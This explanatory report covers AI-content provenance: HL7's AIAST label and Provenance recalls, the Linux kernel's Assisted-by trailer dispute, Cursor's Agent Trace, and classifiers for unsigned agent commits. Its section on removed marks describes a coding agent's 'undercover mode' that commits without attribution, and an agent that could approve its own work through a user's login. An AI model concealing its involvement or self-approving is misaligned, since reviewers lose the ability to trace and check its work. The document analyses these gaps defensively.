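The `meta.security` field holds security labels and is in the same place in every resource, so software can find the code there without first checking whether the resource is a lab result or an appointment report, and without a second query. HL7 treats origin as a security matter because security covers the integrity of data as well as its confidentiality.

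When applied to a whole record, `AIAST` means that an AI produced or changed at least one part. It does not show which part, how much of it, or whether a clinician checked it. The code's definition in HL7's *ValueSet ProvenanceVS* gives clinical decision support, machine learning and algorithms as examples, so output from a simple warning system and output from a large language model can carry the same code.

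A system can also mark single fields, much as some coding tools mark single lines. In HL7's example, an AI contributed only the conclusion of a diagnostic report, and the coded form of that conclusion has its own label, shown here with two long addresses shortened:

```json
"conclusionCode": [{
  "extension": [{
    "url": ".../extension-inline-sec-label",
    "valueCoding": {
      "code": "AIAST",
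      "system": ".../v3-ObservationValue"
    }
  }],
  "coding": [{
    "system": "http://snomed.info/sct",
    "code": "428763004",
    "display": "Staphylococcus aureus bacteraemia"
  }]
}]
```

A program that recommends drugs could ignore this conclusion and still use the rest of the report. The whole report also needs `AIAST`, along with a second code, `PROCESSINLINE`, which means that some fields have their own marks.

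Developers who started early should check which version they followed. In the January 2026 ballot version, a label on the whole record meant that an AI had influenced all of it, and a record with marked fields needed only `PROCESSINLINE` at the top. Software written for that version can wrongly treat a newer record with one AI-written field as entirely AI-written. Newer software that checks only for `AIAST` at the top can miss the marked fields in older records.

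### What the Provenance resource contains

HL7's example of a Provenance resource belongs to a blood culture result. Shortened, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "Observation/f206" }],
  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "verifier" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/pract" }
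    },
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "author" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/TheAI" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `target` is the lab result, the author is the AI and the verifier is a practitioner. In FHIR, a "device" can be software, so the `Device` record holds the AI's name, version and manufacturer. Further entries can list the prompt and patient data the AI received, or link to a model card, which is the developer's description of the model. The dates in the full example need correcting before it is used as a template, because the hospital records the AI's work in 2016, a year before the work began.

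The list of inputs may not include everything the AI searched. In another of HL7's examples, an AI helps a doctor write an appointment report, and the Provenance resource lists only the information that the AI selected as relevant and used. A separate audit trail can show that the AI searched the patient's entire history. The guide describes the audit trail as a complement to Provenance but does not define a format for it.

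### How the label became mandatory

The January ballot version presented the label and the Provenance resource as two methods and let developers choose according to their needs. A later build strongly recommended using both but still did not require the label, on the grounds that labels might have adverse effects in some uses. It gave no example of such an effect.

The practical argument for making the label mandatory prevailed. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) reports on a developers' meeting on 6 August at which John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security group, presented the guide. Moehrke said that software that can't rely on a label has to query for Provenance every time, and that nearly everyone in the project's online discussion wanted to make the label mandatory. HL7 recorded the decision in its change log at about the same time: the label "is required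 always".

The requirement applies only to systems that claim to follow the guide, and the guide is not final. In August, the group was still working through the ballot comments, and a second ballot was possible. By late November, HL7's working copy was labeled version 1.0.0 with the status "Trial-use", but HL7 did not yet consider it an authorized publication.

### Recalling the work of a faulty model

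HL7 kept the Provenance resource optional, for use where a hospital's policy, a regulation or another guide calls for the details. This saves storage and avoids keeping prompts that may contain sensitive patient data. The cost becomes clear when a model turns out to be faulty, because `AIAST` does not identify the model. With Provenance, HL7's recall procedure works as follows:

1. Staff find the `Device` record for the faulty model, in this case `Device/TheAI`.
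2. They search for every Provenance resource that names it, with `GET /Provenance?agent=Device/TheAI`.
3. They follow the `target` of each result to the entry itself, which could be a lab result, a procedure or a response to an insurance claim.
4. They flag those entries for review and contact patients where necessary.

A flagged entry may still be correct. The search also excludes other models' work. In HL7's example, it correctly omits an observation by a second AI.

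Suppose a hospital has 100,000 entries with the AI label, and the faulty model wrote 3,000 of them. Staff can use Provenance to find and review those 3,000. If they have only the label, they can narrow the search by date or department, but they may have to check all 100,000 to be sure of finding every entry the model wrote. Some entries may name the device directly, and the vendor may have its own log, but the hospital can't count on either.

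The procedure also depends on how precisely the hospital identifies its models. HL7 advises creating a separate `Device` record for each new combination of software, model and prompt. If the hospital reuses one record for years, a search for a faulty version's output also returns the output of every version that worked properly.

A similar search finds everything that an AI derived from a faulty input. In HL7's example, an AI turned a PDF of lab results into structured data. If the PDF later proves unreliable, `GET /Provenance?entity=DocumentReference/Lab-Results-PDF` finds the output. The search also works for prompts if the hospital stores each one as a separate document. If a prompt is embedded in the Provenance resource instead, someone has to open that resource to find it.

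A second AI may have used a faulty entry as its input, so staff should combine the two searches by running the input search on every entry they flagged, and then on whatever that search finds. The searches usually stop where a clinician read a faulty entry and typed a conclusion by hand, because nothing in the data connects the conclusion to the entry.

An earlier build of the guide suggested that very detailed records might not be worth keeping once an organization has finished trying out a new model. That is poor advice for recalls, because a fault can surface years later. A better compromise is to require every AI-written entry to have a minimal Provenance resource that records the target, time and exact `Device`, and to leave the prompt and other inputs optional.

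### Model cards after the new US rule

A hospital also needs information about a model to notice faults in it, and vendors in the United States will soon have to provide less of this information. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that a new federal rule drops model cards from the certification of health software. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, known risks and performance. This duty ends on 28 December 2026, as does developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

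One of the government's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. Some commenters on the rule replied that the cards were mainly for the people who buy the software and oversee its safety. Both points support HL7's split between a short label for everyone and details for those who investigate. But a Provenance resource can link to a model card only if the hospital has the card, so hospitals should now write the 31 facts into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

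### Two German practices

Malte Sussdorff, a developer at the German company cognovis, told the August meeting that two medical practices with about ten doctors were using the guide in routine work. According to Health Samurai, the practices' software turns speech into text, replaces details that identify the patient, and has a language model suggest structured entries. A doctor approves the suggestions, and the software saves them with Provenance attached.

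Sussdorff said that connecting the guide to the product took about an hour with an AI agent, followed by a day of implementation. At that point the product recorded only Provenance. During the meeting, Moehrke persuaded Sussdorff to add the label as well, because it lets the product show a simple "AI assisted" tag next to each field an AI has touched. The doctor can click the tag to open the full Provenance.

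Chains of AI systems are harder to record. If a patient says "no fever" but the record lists "fever", the error could come from the transcription or from the model that extracted the entry. The guide does not yet explain how to represent such chains. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource, labels it as dictation and gives it its own Provenance resource, so an investigator can tell which step went wrong.

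The deployment is good evidence that a small team can implement the guide quickly. Health Samurai gives no figures on errors in the notes or on how often doctors correct the suggestions, so the deployment is not evidence that the records are better.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose model-card format the guide supports, also describes hands-on work on the guide at an HL7 testing event in January.

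### What "reviewed by a human" should mean

The `AIAST` code is the same whether a doctor reviewed the entry or nobody did. The ballot version had an experimental code for AI content that a clinician had reviewed and asserted, but HL7 has since removed it. A reviewer's name now goes in the optional Provenance resource.

Even there, the verifier's entry in HL7's example contains only a role and a link to a person. The same is true of HL7's records about the guide itself. The change history of one of its code lists gives GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as the author and Moehrke as the verifier, but does not show what Moehrke checked.

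HL7 expects that people may rely on AI output with less scrutiny if a person has verified it. A careless approval can therefore do more harm than no approval, because it may discourage the next reader from checking.

cognovis' *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026) has separate codes for AI content that a person has reviewed and AI content that a person has approved. The distinction is useful, because a manager can approve a text without checking any of its facts. However, the definitions are one line each and don't specify what a review involves. The EU guidelines' standard for reviewing published text, which includes checking the facts, would work here too.

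Review easily becomes a formality when software demands it for every entry. If a doctor can't save a note without clicking "Approve", every saved note lists a verifier, and the field no longer shows which notes someone actually checked.

A record of what reviewers changed is more informative. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot by Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, in which AI helps decide whether to authorize treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised this to 84%. If clinicians overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests the AI had not approved (22 of 38 percentage points). The figures come from a news report on government records and concern payment decisions rather than clinical notes, but they show that the review changed many outcomes.

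Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. A doctor who approved 300 drafts in a month, changed none and spent four seconds on each probably did not read them. A low rate of changes alone proves little, because the drafts may be good. The hospital can check whether they are by having a second clinician compare a random sample of approved notes with the original recordings.

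### The outage ticket

The same pattern works for the ticket in the outage example. A visible label beside the "Cause" field would show Jonas that an agent wrote it, and a linked record would contain the details:

```json
{
  "ticket": "OPS-47",
  "ticket_version": 3,
  "ai_fields": ["cause", "resolution"],
  "agent": "incident-agent 2.3",
  "model": "example-model-4",
  "requested_by": "mara@example.com",
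  "inputs": ["checkout-server-log-2026-11-12"],
  "prompt": "incident-prompt-18",
  "written_at": "2026-11-12T16:25:00Z",
  "log_id": "run-90417",
  "review": {
    "reviewer": "",
    "reviewed_at": "",
    "version_checked": "",
    "checked": "nothing",
    "changes": ""
  }
}
```

The names are invented for this example. The agent and the model have separate fields because several agents may use the same model, and a fault in that model would affect them all. The `log_id` links the entry to the platform's audit log. The software can fill in everything except the description of what the reviewer checked.

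Ticketing products store much less than this. The table compares HL7's guide with Jira's history for the earlier case, in which a user accepted a change proposed by Rovo, Jira's built-in agent.

| Information about the change | HL7's guide | Jira's history in the Rovo case |
|---|---|---|
| Which field changed | Field-level label or Provenance | Yes |
| That an AI was involved | `AIAST`, required | No |
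| Agent and model version | `Device` in Provenance | No |
| Who asked for the change | Can be an agent in Provenance | Names the user, but as the editor |
| Inputs and prompt | Entities in Provenance | No |
| Who reviewed it | Verifier in Provenance | Does not separate approval from editing |
| What the reviewer checked | Not in HL7's example | No |

Even if Atlassian starts naming the agent in the history, a company will still have to record the model version, the inputs and the review.

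Custom fields on the ticket are the easiest place to start, and Jonas could see them, but an ordinary field holds only its current value. If a newer version of the agent updates the ticket next month, "incident-agent 2.4" replaces "incident-agent 2.3", and a search for the older version's work no longer finds the ticket. The company should therefore save a new linked record for every change, as FHIR does with Provenance, and use the custom fields only to display the latest one. It also has to keep the linked records for as long as the tickets and include them whenever it archives old tickets.

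If the company also kept such records for its wiki, it could undo much of the damage in the outage example. If the agent's model turned out to misread server logs, a search for `example-model-4` would find the ticket and the wiki page. A second search, for anything that used either as an input, would find the second agent's decision to raise the connection limit again. Neither search would find what Jonas concluded from reading the page, so someone would still have to tell him.

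## Marking code and its change history

The agent in the outage example also changed the code, and a code change leaves a fuller record than a ticket or a wiki page. Most software teams use Git, a version control system that stores every saved change with a name, a date and a message. Git does not record whether a person or an agent made the change, so the team has to add that information and preserve it when developers reorganize the history.

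### Commits and trailers

A commit is one saved change. Its identifier is a 40-character hash of the files, message, author, date and preceding commit, so changing any of these changes the identifier. The author's name comes from the settings of the computer that made the commit, so an agent running on Mara's laptop will normally commit as Mara.

Trailers are structured lines at the end of the commit message, each with a name, a colon and a value. The outage fix could have three of them:

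```text
Raise the database connection limit to 200

Checkout failed for 47 minutes on 12 November. The server logs
suggest that the service ran out of connections. Nobody has
confirmed this.

Assisted-by: incident-agent:example-model-4
Reviewed-by: Ines <ines@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Mara <mara@example.com>
```

Ines is the colleague who approved the change. The trailers list the agent, the reviewer and the person who takes responsibility on separate lines, whereas Jira's history put everything under one name. The trailers don't show that Ines looked only at the test results. Software can search the trailers. For example, `git log --grep='^Assisted-by:'` lists every commit with an `Assisted-by` trailer.

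Trailers are ordinary text that anyone can type or leave out. Despite its name, `Signed-off-by` is not a digital signature. Some coding tools add trailers automatically, but users can often change or remove them. Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for naming GitHub Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases.

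### The Linux kernel's rules

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried a marking rule on thousands of commits. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding `Signed-off-by`, because that line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's license. Only a person can legally make that statement. The person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug prepares the commit but must never send anything itself.

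The other part concerned disclosure. Contributors who had help from an AI were to add a trailer in this form:

```text
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The optional tools at the end were specialized analysis programs. Ordinary ones such as editors and compilers did not belong there.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the trailer to `Assisted-by: LLM` ("large language model"). Brauner, a kernel maintainer, complained that the Git history had become free advertising for AI companies and that nobody had explained what the model names were for. With the short form, reviewers would still know to look carefully.

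Jonathan Corbet, who manages the kernel's documentation, replied the same day with two reasons for the model names. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to be prone to certain kinds of security flaws. Corbet would not predict whether either use would matter. The second use is the same kind of recall that HL7 designed for patient records, and it is impossible if every commit is labeled only "LLM".

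Another developer wanted the trailer to describe the work. The suggested forms survive in Brauner's reply, which Laurent Pinchart quoted the next day. They ranged from `Assisted-by: LLM # translate commit message` to one for a contributor who had the model do everything and understood none of it. A reviewer learns far more from such descriptions than from a model name. Konstantin Ryabitsev later showed that an agent can easily learn to fill in these details, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

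Brauner doubted that anyone could enforce the extra detail consistently and suggested dropping the general rule. Each subsystem (a part of the kernel with its own maintainers) could then set a rule for itself. Jeff Layton sent a patch to remove the requirement, arguing that the data were flawed and had no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that the trailer was already useful for many patches.

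The rule's main weakness was enforcement. One participant wrote that people could deny using AI, and that even obvious signs of it were not proof. On 22 July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* reported that at least one maintainer stripped the trailers from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter form would end the practice. Layton pointed out that the project's own format checker rejected the new form.

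### What became of the trailer

Brauner's version won at first, and by September the rule in the Linux kernel source tree was to use `Assisted-by: LLM`. The requirement lasted only a few weeks, because the developer Sasha Levin proposed removing it in October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports his evidence that only about 10% of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 had the trailer, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it.

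On 15 October, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, but Linuxiac cautioned a day later that nobody had merged the patch yet. By early November, the Linux kernel policy no longer had a section on attribution, and its bug-fixing instructions no longer mentioned the trailer. It still banned agents from adding `Signed-off-by`.

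The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open about which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. Linuxiac reported that the October proposal would leave this separate document unchanged, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. According to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

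Pinchart had asked for this in July and cited the Kubernetes project, which requires disclosure but forbids `Assisted-by` trailers. This approach suits reviewers, who read the email before they accept the code. It works less well for someone like Jonas, who reads the Git history months later and would have to find the original email. Brauner considered the information irrelevant after review, but both of Corbet's uses for it come after that.

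The blog LPAR objects that nobody will now be able to tell readily whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. This objection applies only to the one-tenth of commits that had the trailer, because the old rule did not make this possible for the rest.

A company can enforce such a rule more easily because it controls the agents it runs. The software that starts the agent can add the trailer, and the company's Git server can reject any commit from the agent's account that lacks one. The company should keep the model's name and version, since it needs them for recalls and has less reason to worry about free advertising. The server still won't detect code that Mara pastes in from a chatbot.

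### What an Agent Trace record contains

A trailer covers a whole commit, even if the agent wrote only three of its lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording AI contributions line by line. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 in January with several partners and asked for comments. For each file, a record lists the conversations with an AI that produced code, and for each conversation it lists ranges of lines. Every range can have one of four contributor types:

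- `human`: a developer wrote the code directly.
- `ai`: an AI generated it.
- `mixed`: a person edited an AI's output, or an AI edited a person's code.
- `unknown`: the origin cannot be determined.

The value `mixed` does not distinguish Mara rewriting the agent's function from the agent tidying up hers. The format also has no standard field for a reviewer.

Suppose the outage fix consists of three lines in the file `checkout/db.py`:

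```python
# Limit raised after the checkout outage
MAX_CONNECTIONS = 200
CONNECTION_TIMEOUT = 30
```

They are lines 12 to 14 of the file. The record could look like this, with the commit identifier shortened from 40 characters to four and an invented hash:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "3f2b8c1e-5d47-4a9b-8e21-6c0d9f7a1b52",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T16:40:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "a41c" },
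  "tool": { "name": "incident-agent", "version": "2.3" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "checkout/db.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "https://agents.example.com/runs/90417",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "example/example-model-4"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 14,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5be07c21"
      }]
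    }]
  }]
}
```

The `url` links to the agent's run, where an investigator could see how the agent identified the cause. The `content_hash` is a fingerprint of the three lines, which helps software find them again if someone moves them. It doesn't protect against forgery, because the record is unsigned and Murmur3, the hash function in the draft's examples, is built for speed rather than security.

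All the complete examples in the draft give the version as `0.1.0`, but its schema allows only two-part version numbers, so a strict validator would reject the examples. The record above therefore uses `0.1`.

The draft lets tool makers choose where to store the records. A record that names its commit cannot be part of that commit, because adding it would change the commit's identifier. Teams can use a database or Git notes, which attach text to a commit without altering it. Git does not send notes to other computers by default, so teams that use them have to set this up.

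### An edit, a squash and a rebase

The next day, Mara adds five lines of comments at the top of the file and lowers the limit from 200 to 150. The agent's three lines are now lines 17 to 19, and Mara's change is a new commit, `b7d2`.

To find out who wrote the timeout on line 19, software first runs `git blame`, which shows that commit `a41c` last changed the line. The record for that commit has the range 12 to 14. Under the draft, the software then looks for the range containing the line, but 19 is outside it. The software has to use the line's number in that commit, 14, which `git blame -n` shows.

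Line 18, which holds the limit, now leads to `b7d2`. If Mara's editor doesn't write records, the lookup finds nothing, and a poorly designed tool might treat the whole line as human work even though Mara changed only the number. The content hash no longer matches either, because it covers all three lines together. If each line had its own range, the other two would still match.

Many teams squash a branch when they merge it, which combines its commits into one. If Mara's team does this, `git blame` shows a new commit, `e5f0`, for all eight lines, and the agent's record still names `a41c`. A script that simply copied the record to `e5f0` would point to the wrong lines. The correct ranges would be:

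```json
"ranges": [
  { "start_line": 17, "end_line": 17 },
  { "start_line": 18, "end_line": 18,
    "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } },
  { "start_line": 19, "end_line": 19 }
]
```

The `Assisted-by` trailer survives the squash only if someone includes it in the new commit's message. It then applies to the whole commit, including Mara's five lines of comments.

Suppose Mara rebases the branch instead, replaying its commits on top of a newer version of the main code. The trailer survives because the commit messages stay the same. But the commits get new identifiers, because each identifier depends on the preceding commit, so the record again refers to a commit that is no longer in the history. A script can repair the record using the list of old and new identifiers that Git passes to its `post-rewrite` hook. If the list is missing, the content hash can still help find lines that nobody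 has edited.

Cursor lets each implementation decide how to handle rebases and merges for now and expects the results to influence later versions. Jujutsu, another version control system the draft supports, avoids part of the problem because its change identifiers stay the same through a rebase. In Git, the safest time to write the final record is when the change reaches the main branch, while the records from the working branch are still available. Teams should also keep the trailer, which is less precise but survives more operations.

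### What the 5% figure measures

Nobody knows how much agent-written code is unmarked, but in one dataset, labels based on marks and accounts missed some of it. The dataset, AIDev, is a large collection of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of commits, from the code-hosting site GitHub. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that AIDev had labeled human. According to Horikawa and colleagues, 5.0% of them, or about 330, contained explicit agent identifiers.

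This can happen because AIDev identifies agents in different ways. GitHub Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. Claude Code works under the developer's account, so AIDev can identify it only by the text Claude Code adds. If someone runs an agent locally and submits the result personally, the pull request can therefore end up in the human group.

The 5% is a lower bound on agent involvement in that group. It shows that a human account is poor evidence of human work, and that researchers who compare the two groups are partly comparing agents with agents. It does not measure how often marks are missing, because these pull requests had identifiers that the dataset failed to count. Pull requests with no identifier could raise the figure slightly or multiply it several times.

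An identifier also doesn't show how much the agent wrote. The human sample comes from GitHub projects with more than 500 stars, a measure of popularity, so the figure doesn't apply to a company's private code.

The kernel's 10% figure has a similar limit. It is the share of all commits that have a trailer, whereas coverage is the share of AI-assisted commits that have one. If AI had helped with 20% of the commits, coverage would have been about half, and if it had helped with 80%, about an eighth. Contributors also have a reason to omit the trailer, because maintainers may review AI-marked code more strictly.

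Examining a pull request closely may not show whether its code was AI-generated. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's signature, and the available evidence could not show who was right.

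### Classifiers for unsigned agent work

Researchers have built classifiers that try to recognize agents' work without such marks. Ghaleb's AgenTag examines a pull request's title and description, its commit messages, the added code, and 41 measurements such as the number of files changed. Before training, it removes the agents' names, links and standard phrases. It then turns the rest into numbers and learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together. It gives a new pull request the label of the nearest group, or labels it as the work of an unknown agent if it is far from every group. AgenTag can add another agent with ten labeled examples.

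AgenTag told five agents apart with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision (the share of positive results that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases found), and a perfect score is 1. The 0.96 is an average that gives most weight to OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about 65% of the agents' pull requests. When each agent counted equally, the score was 0.84. AgenTag scored 0.89 at separating agents from people in a test with a balanced mix, and it detected agents it had never seen with an AUC of 0.84.

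Agents stood out by how they described their changes, and the code itself contributed almost nothing to these results. Removing the names and standard phrases lowered the F1 score by only 0.026.

Horikawa and colleagues took on the harder task of classifying single commits in projects the classifier had not seen, with agents' commits as frequent as they are in practice. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 projects and removed the signatures. Their main classifier used decision trees to combine measurements of the message, the size of the change and the code's style. Other classifiers used word frequencies. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, with no special training, did about as well on a sample.

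The best AUC was 0.859, but agents had signed only about 6% of the recent commits, and precision never exceeded 0.332, so about two of every three flagged commits were labeled human. The true precision could be higher, because "human" here means only that the researchers found no signature, and some of those commits may be unsigned agent work.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline scores suggest, because precision falls when AI work is rare, as in Schnell's essay example. If AgenTag's precision and recall were both 0.89 in the balanced test, its precision would fall to about 0.34 on a set where agents wrote 59 of every 1,000 pull requests.

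Much of the evidence that an agent wrote a commit comes from the length of the message. In a typical project, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. A developer who asks the agent for one-line messages removes much of the evidence, and a colleague who explains every change carefully looks more like an agent.

The classifiers also perform poorly on unfamiliar agents and can lose accuracy over time. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-frequency classifier recognized its commits with an AUC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. For Copilot, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits contained a standard text from squash merges. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that such scores can help a team decide which commits to review first. They also conclude that makers of coding agents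 should record attribution when the agent commits, because no classifier can restore a signature afterwards.

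## Marks that are removed, forged or never applied

A commit without an `Assisted-by` line may be human work, but the agent's software may also have failed to add the line, or someone may have deleted it. The line can also be false. In messages and documents too, marks get lost by accident, people remove them on purpose, AI text passes as human or human-approved, and human text ends up with an AI mark. Protecting a mark against one of these failures may not protect it against another.

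### Marks lost by accident

Accidental removal is probably the most common failure in an office, because it needs no motive. For example, a colleague may export a wiki page to PDF without the fields that record its origin. C2PA warns that platforms without support for Content Credentials may routinely remove or corrupt them, for example when a social network resizes a picture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also names screenshots and most upload paths as causes of such loss.

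A screenshot of an agent's chat message drops the metadata and any signed record, but it keeps the "AI generated" label if the label is in the frame. A watermark in the wording can also survive, because software can extract the text from the image. Marks in the visible text and logs stored separately from the message therefore best survive accidental removal.

A mark can also fail validation even if the file has not changed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* shows an image, from a pilot program of Arizona's Secretary of State, that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. Companies have to keep some records for more than a year, and an auditor who sees "invalid" on an old report may suspect tampering.

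### Marks removed or left off on purpose

A supplier that charges for human writing has a reason to remove an AI mark, and so does an employee who used a tool the company hasn't approved. Even a signed mark is easy to delete, because a file stripped of its signed record looks like one that never had a record.

Marks are sometimes removed for honest reasons. C2PA accepts that a publisher may replace a detailed record with one that contains only its own publishing information. But Chinese rules on synthetic content forbid anyone to delete, alter or conceal required labels, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026).

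A tool can also leave the mark off from the start. After the source code of Anthropic's coding agent leaked, *Inside Claude Code* described a previously undisclosed "undercover mode" in which the agent commits to public repositories without a signature or other sign of its activity. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked what we found inside* (2026) explains that the mode is for Anthropic's employees and keeps the agent from accidentally revealing internal information. That is an ordinary business reason, but readers of the project's history can't tell that an agent took part.

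The best protection against someone removing a mark is a log they cannot access. A watermark helps if the text is long and the person doesn't rewrite it. Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as governments, to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, but most offices have more reason to worry about a colleague deleting a mark.

### AI text presented as human work

People who are paid for their own work or judged by it gain when marks on AI-generated work are removed, forged or never applied. A manager with a hundred drafts to sign off is also tempted to record a false approval.

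In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed how a valid record can hide the fact that AI made an image. They generated 500 images, added a watermark identifying them as AI content, and then signed Content Credentials that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. The signatures were valid because the researchers had forged nothing and had only left out the field for AI origin. A program that compared the credentials with the watermark sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including those where the two conflicted.

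The researchers made their own signing certificate, so a validator that uses C2PA's trust list would have reported the signer as unknown. But someone with a trusted certificate could leave out the same field.

The equivalent in an office would be Mara pasting the agent's report into a new document and exporting it as a signed PDF. The record would list her office program but not the agent. Comparing the record with a watermark is less conclusive for text than for images, because text watermarks are weaker and Mara might only have had a model proofread her own words. A mismatch is a reason to ask her. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers of images treat a disagreement between the marks as something concrete to investigate.

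Approvals need a separate safeguard. If an agent uses Mara's login and that login can approve documents, the agent can approve its own work in her name. The company should require a step the agent cannot perform, such as touching a hardware security key.

### Human text marked as AI

The clearest recent case involving text came from the code editor Visual Studio Code. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that after a change in March 2026, the editor added "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by developers who had not used Copilot, including some who had turned off its chat functions. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had reviewed the change, apologized and wrote that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI". From version 1.119, the editor adds the line only if the user chooses it.

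A false AI mark can harm the person who wrote the text. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who feared appearing to use an AI tool that their company hadn't approved. False marks in commit messages are also awkward to correct, because replacing a message changes the identifiers of later commits. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request for such a replacement in a repository of 3GPP, the organization that writes mobile network standards. A Git note can add a correction without changing the identifiers, but readers have to know to look for it.

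Users are less likely to omit marks that software sets automatically, but the case also shows that they may not notice when one is wrong.

Some people would deliberately add a false AI mark. Chan warns that an attacker could label genuine human messages as AI-generated to undermine trust in them. An employee who regrets sending an email might also falsely blame an agent for it. Requiring a signature from a known agent makes such claims harder to fake, and a complete log can show that no agent was running at the time.

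### How the marks compare

The table shows how each kind of mark holds up. "Signed header" means the email fields that DKIM protects.

| Mark | Accidental loss | Deliberate removal | AI text passed off as human or approved | Human text marked as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Survives copying only if it is part of the copied text | Anyone who can edit the text can delete it | Anyone can type "reviewed by Mara" | Anyone can type it |
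| Plain metadata | Often lost in copying and export | Easy to delete | Easy to falsify | Easy to falsify |
| Signed header | Lost when a person clicks "Forward" | Easy to delete | Stops outsiders, but not a sender who leaves out the agent | Stops outsiders, but not mistakes by the sender's system |
| Content Credential | Lost in many conversions | Easy to delete | Exposes changes to the record, but the signer can omit the AI's part | Stops outsiders from using a trusted signer's name |
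| Watermark | Survives copying of long passages | Rewriting weakens or removes it | Cannot record approval, but may contradict a claim of human work | Others can imitate it, and proofreading can add it |
| Platform log | Unaffected by copying | Resists users, but not necessarily administrators | Shows what agents did on the platform, but misses pasted text | Can show that no agent acted, if agents have their own accounts |

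Young and colleagues' comparison of methods for images, audio and video shows why companies often combine signed records with watermarks. Signed records are hard to forge, but platforms can remove them. Watermarks are easier to forge but usually remain when content passes through a platform. The combination works less well for text because many short messages can't hold either one.

### The camera that signed an AI image

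The best-documented failure of Content Credentials involves the Nikon Z6III camera. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added signed credentials to the camera, mainly for media organizations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. The company confirmed a fault eight days later.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Over the following weeks, he also got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had certificates could still sign images if their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud. In September, Nikon told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had used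 the feature honestly also lost their proof of origin.

Revoking the certificates had limited effect because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's images failed the check only when someone turned that step on. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates the revocation to November 2025. When the paper appeared in April 2026, Adobe's tool still reported the signature on an AI image from the camera as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's specification makes the revocation check optional because of privacy concerns.

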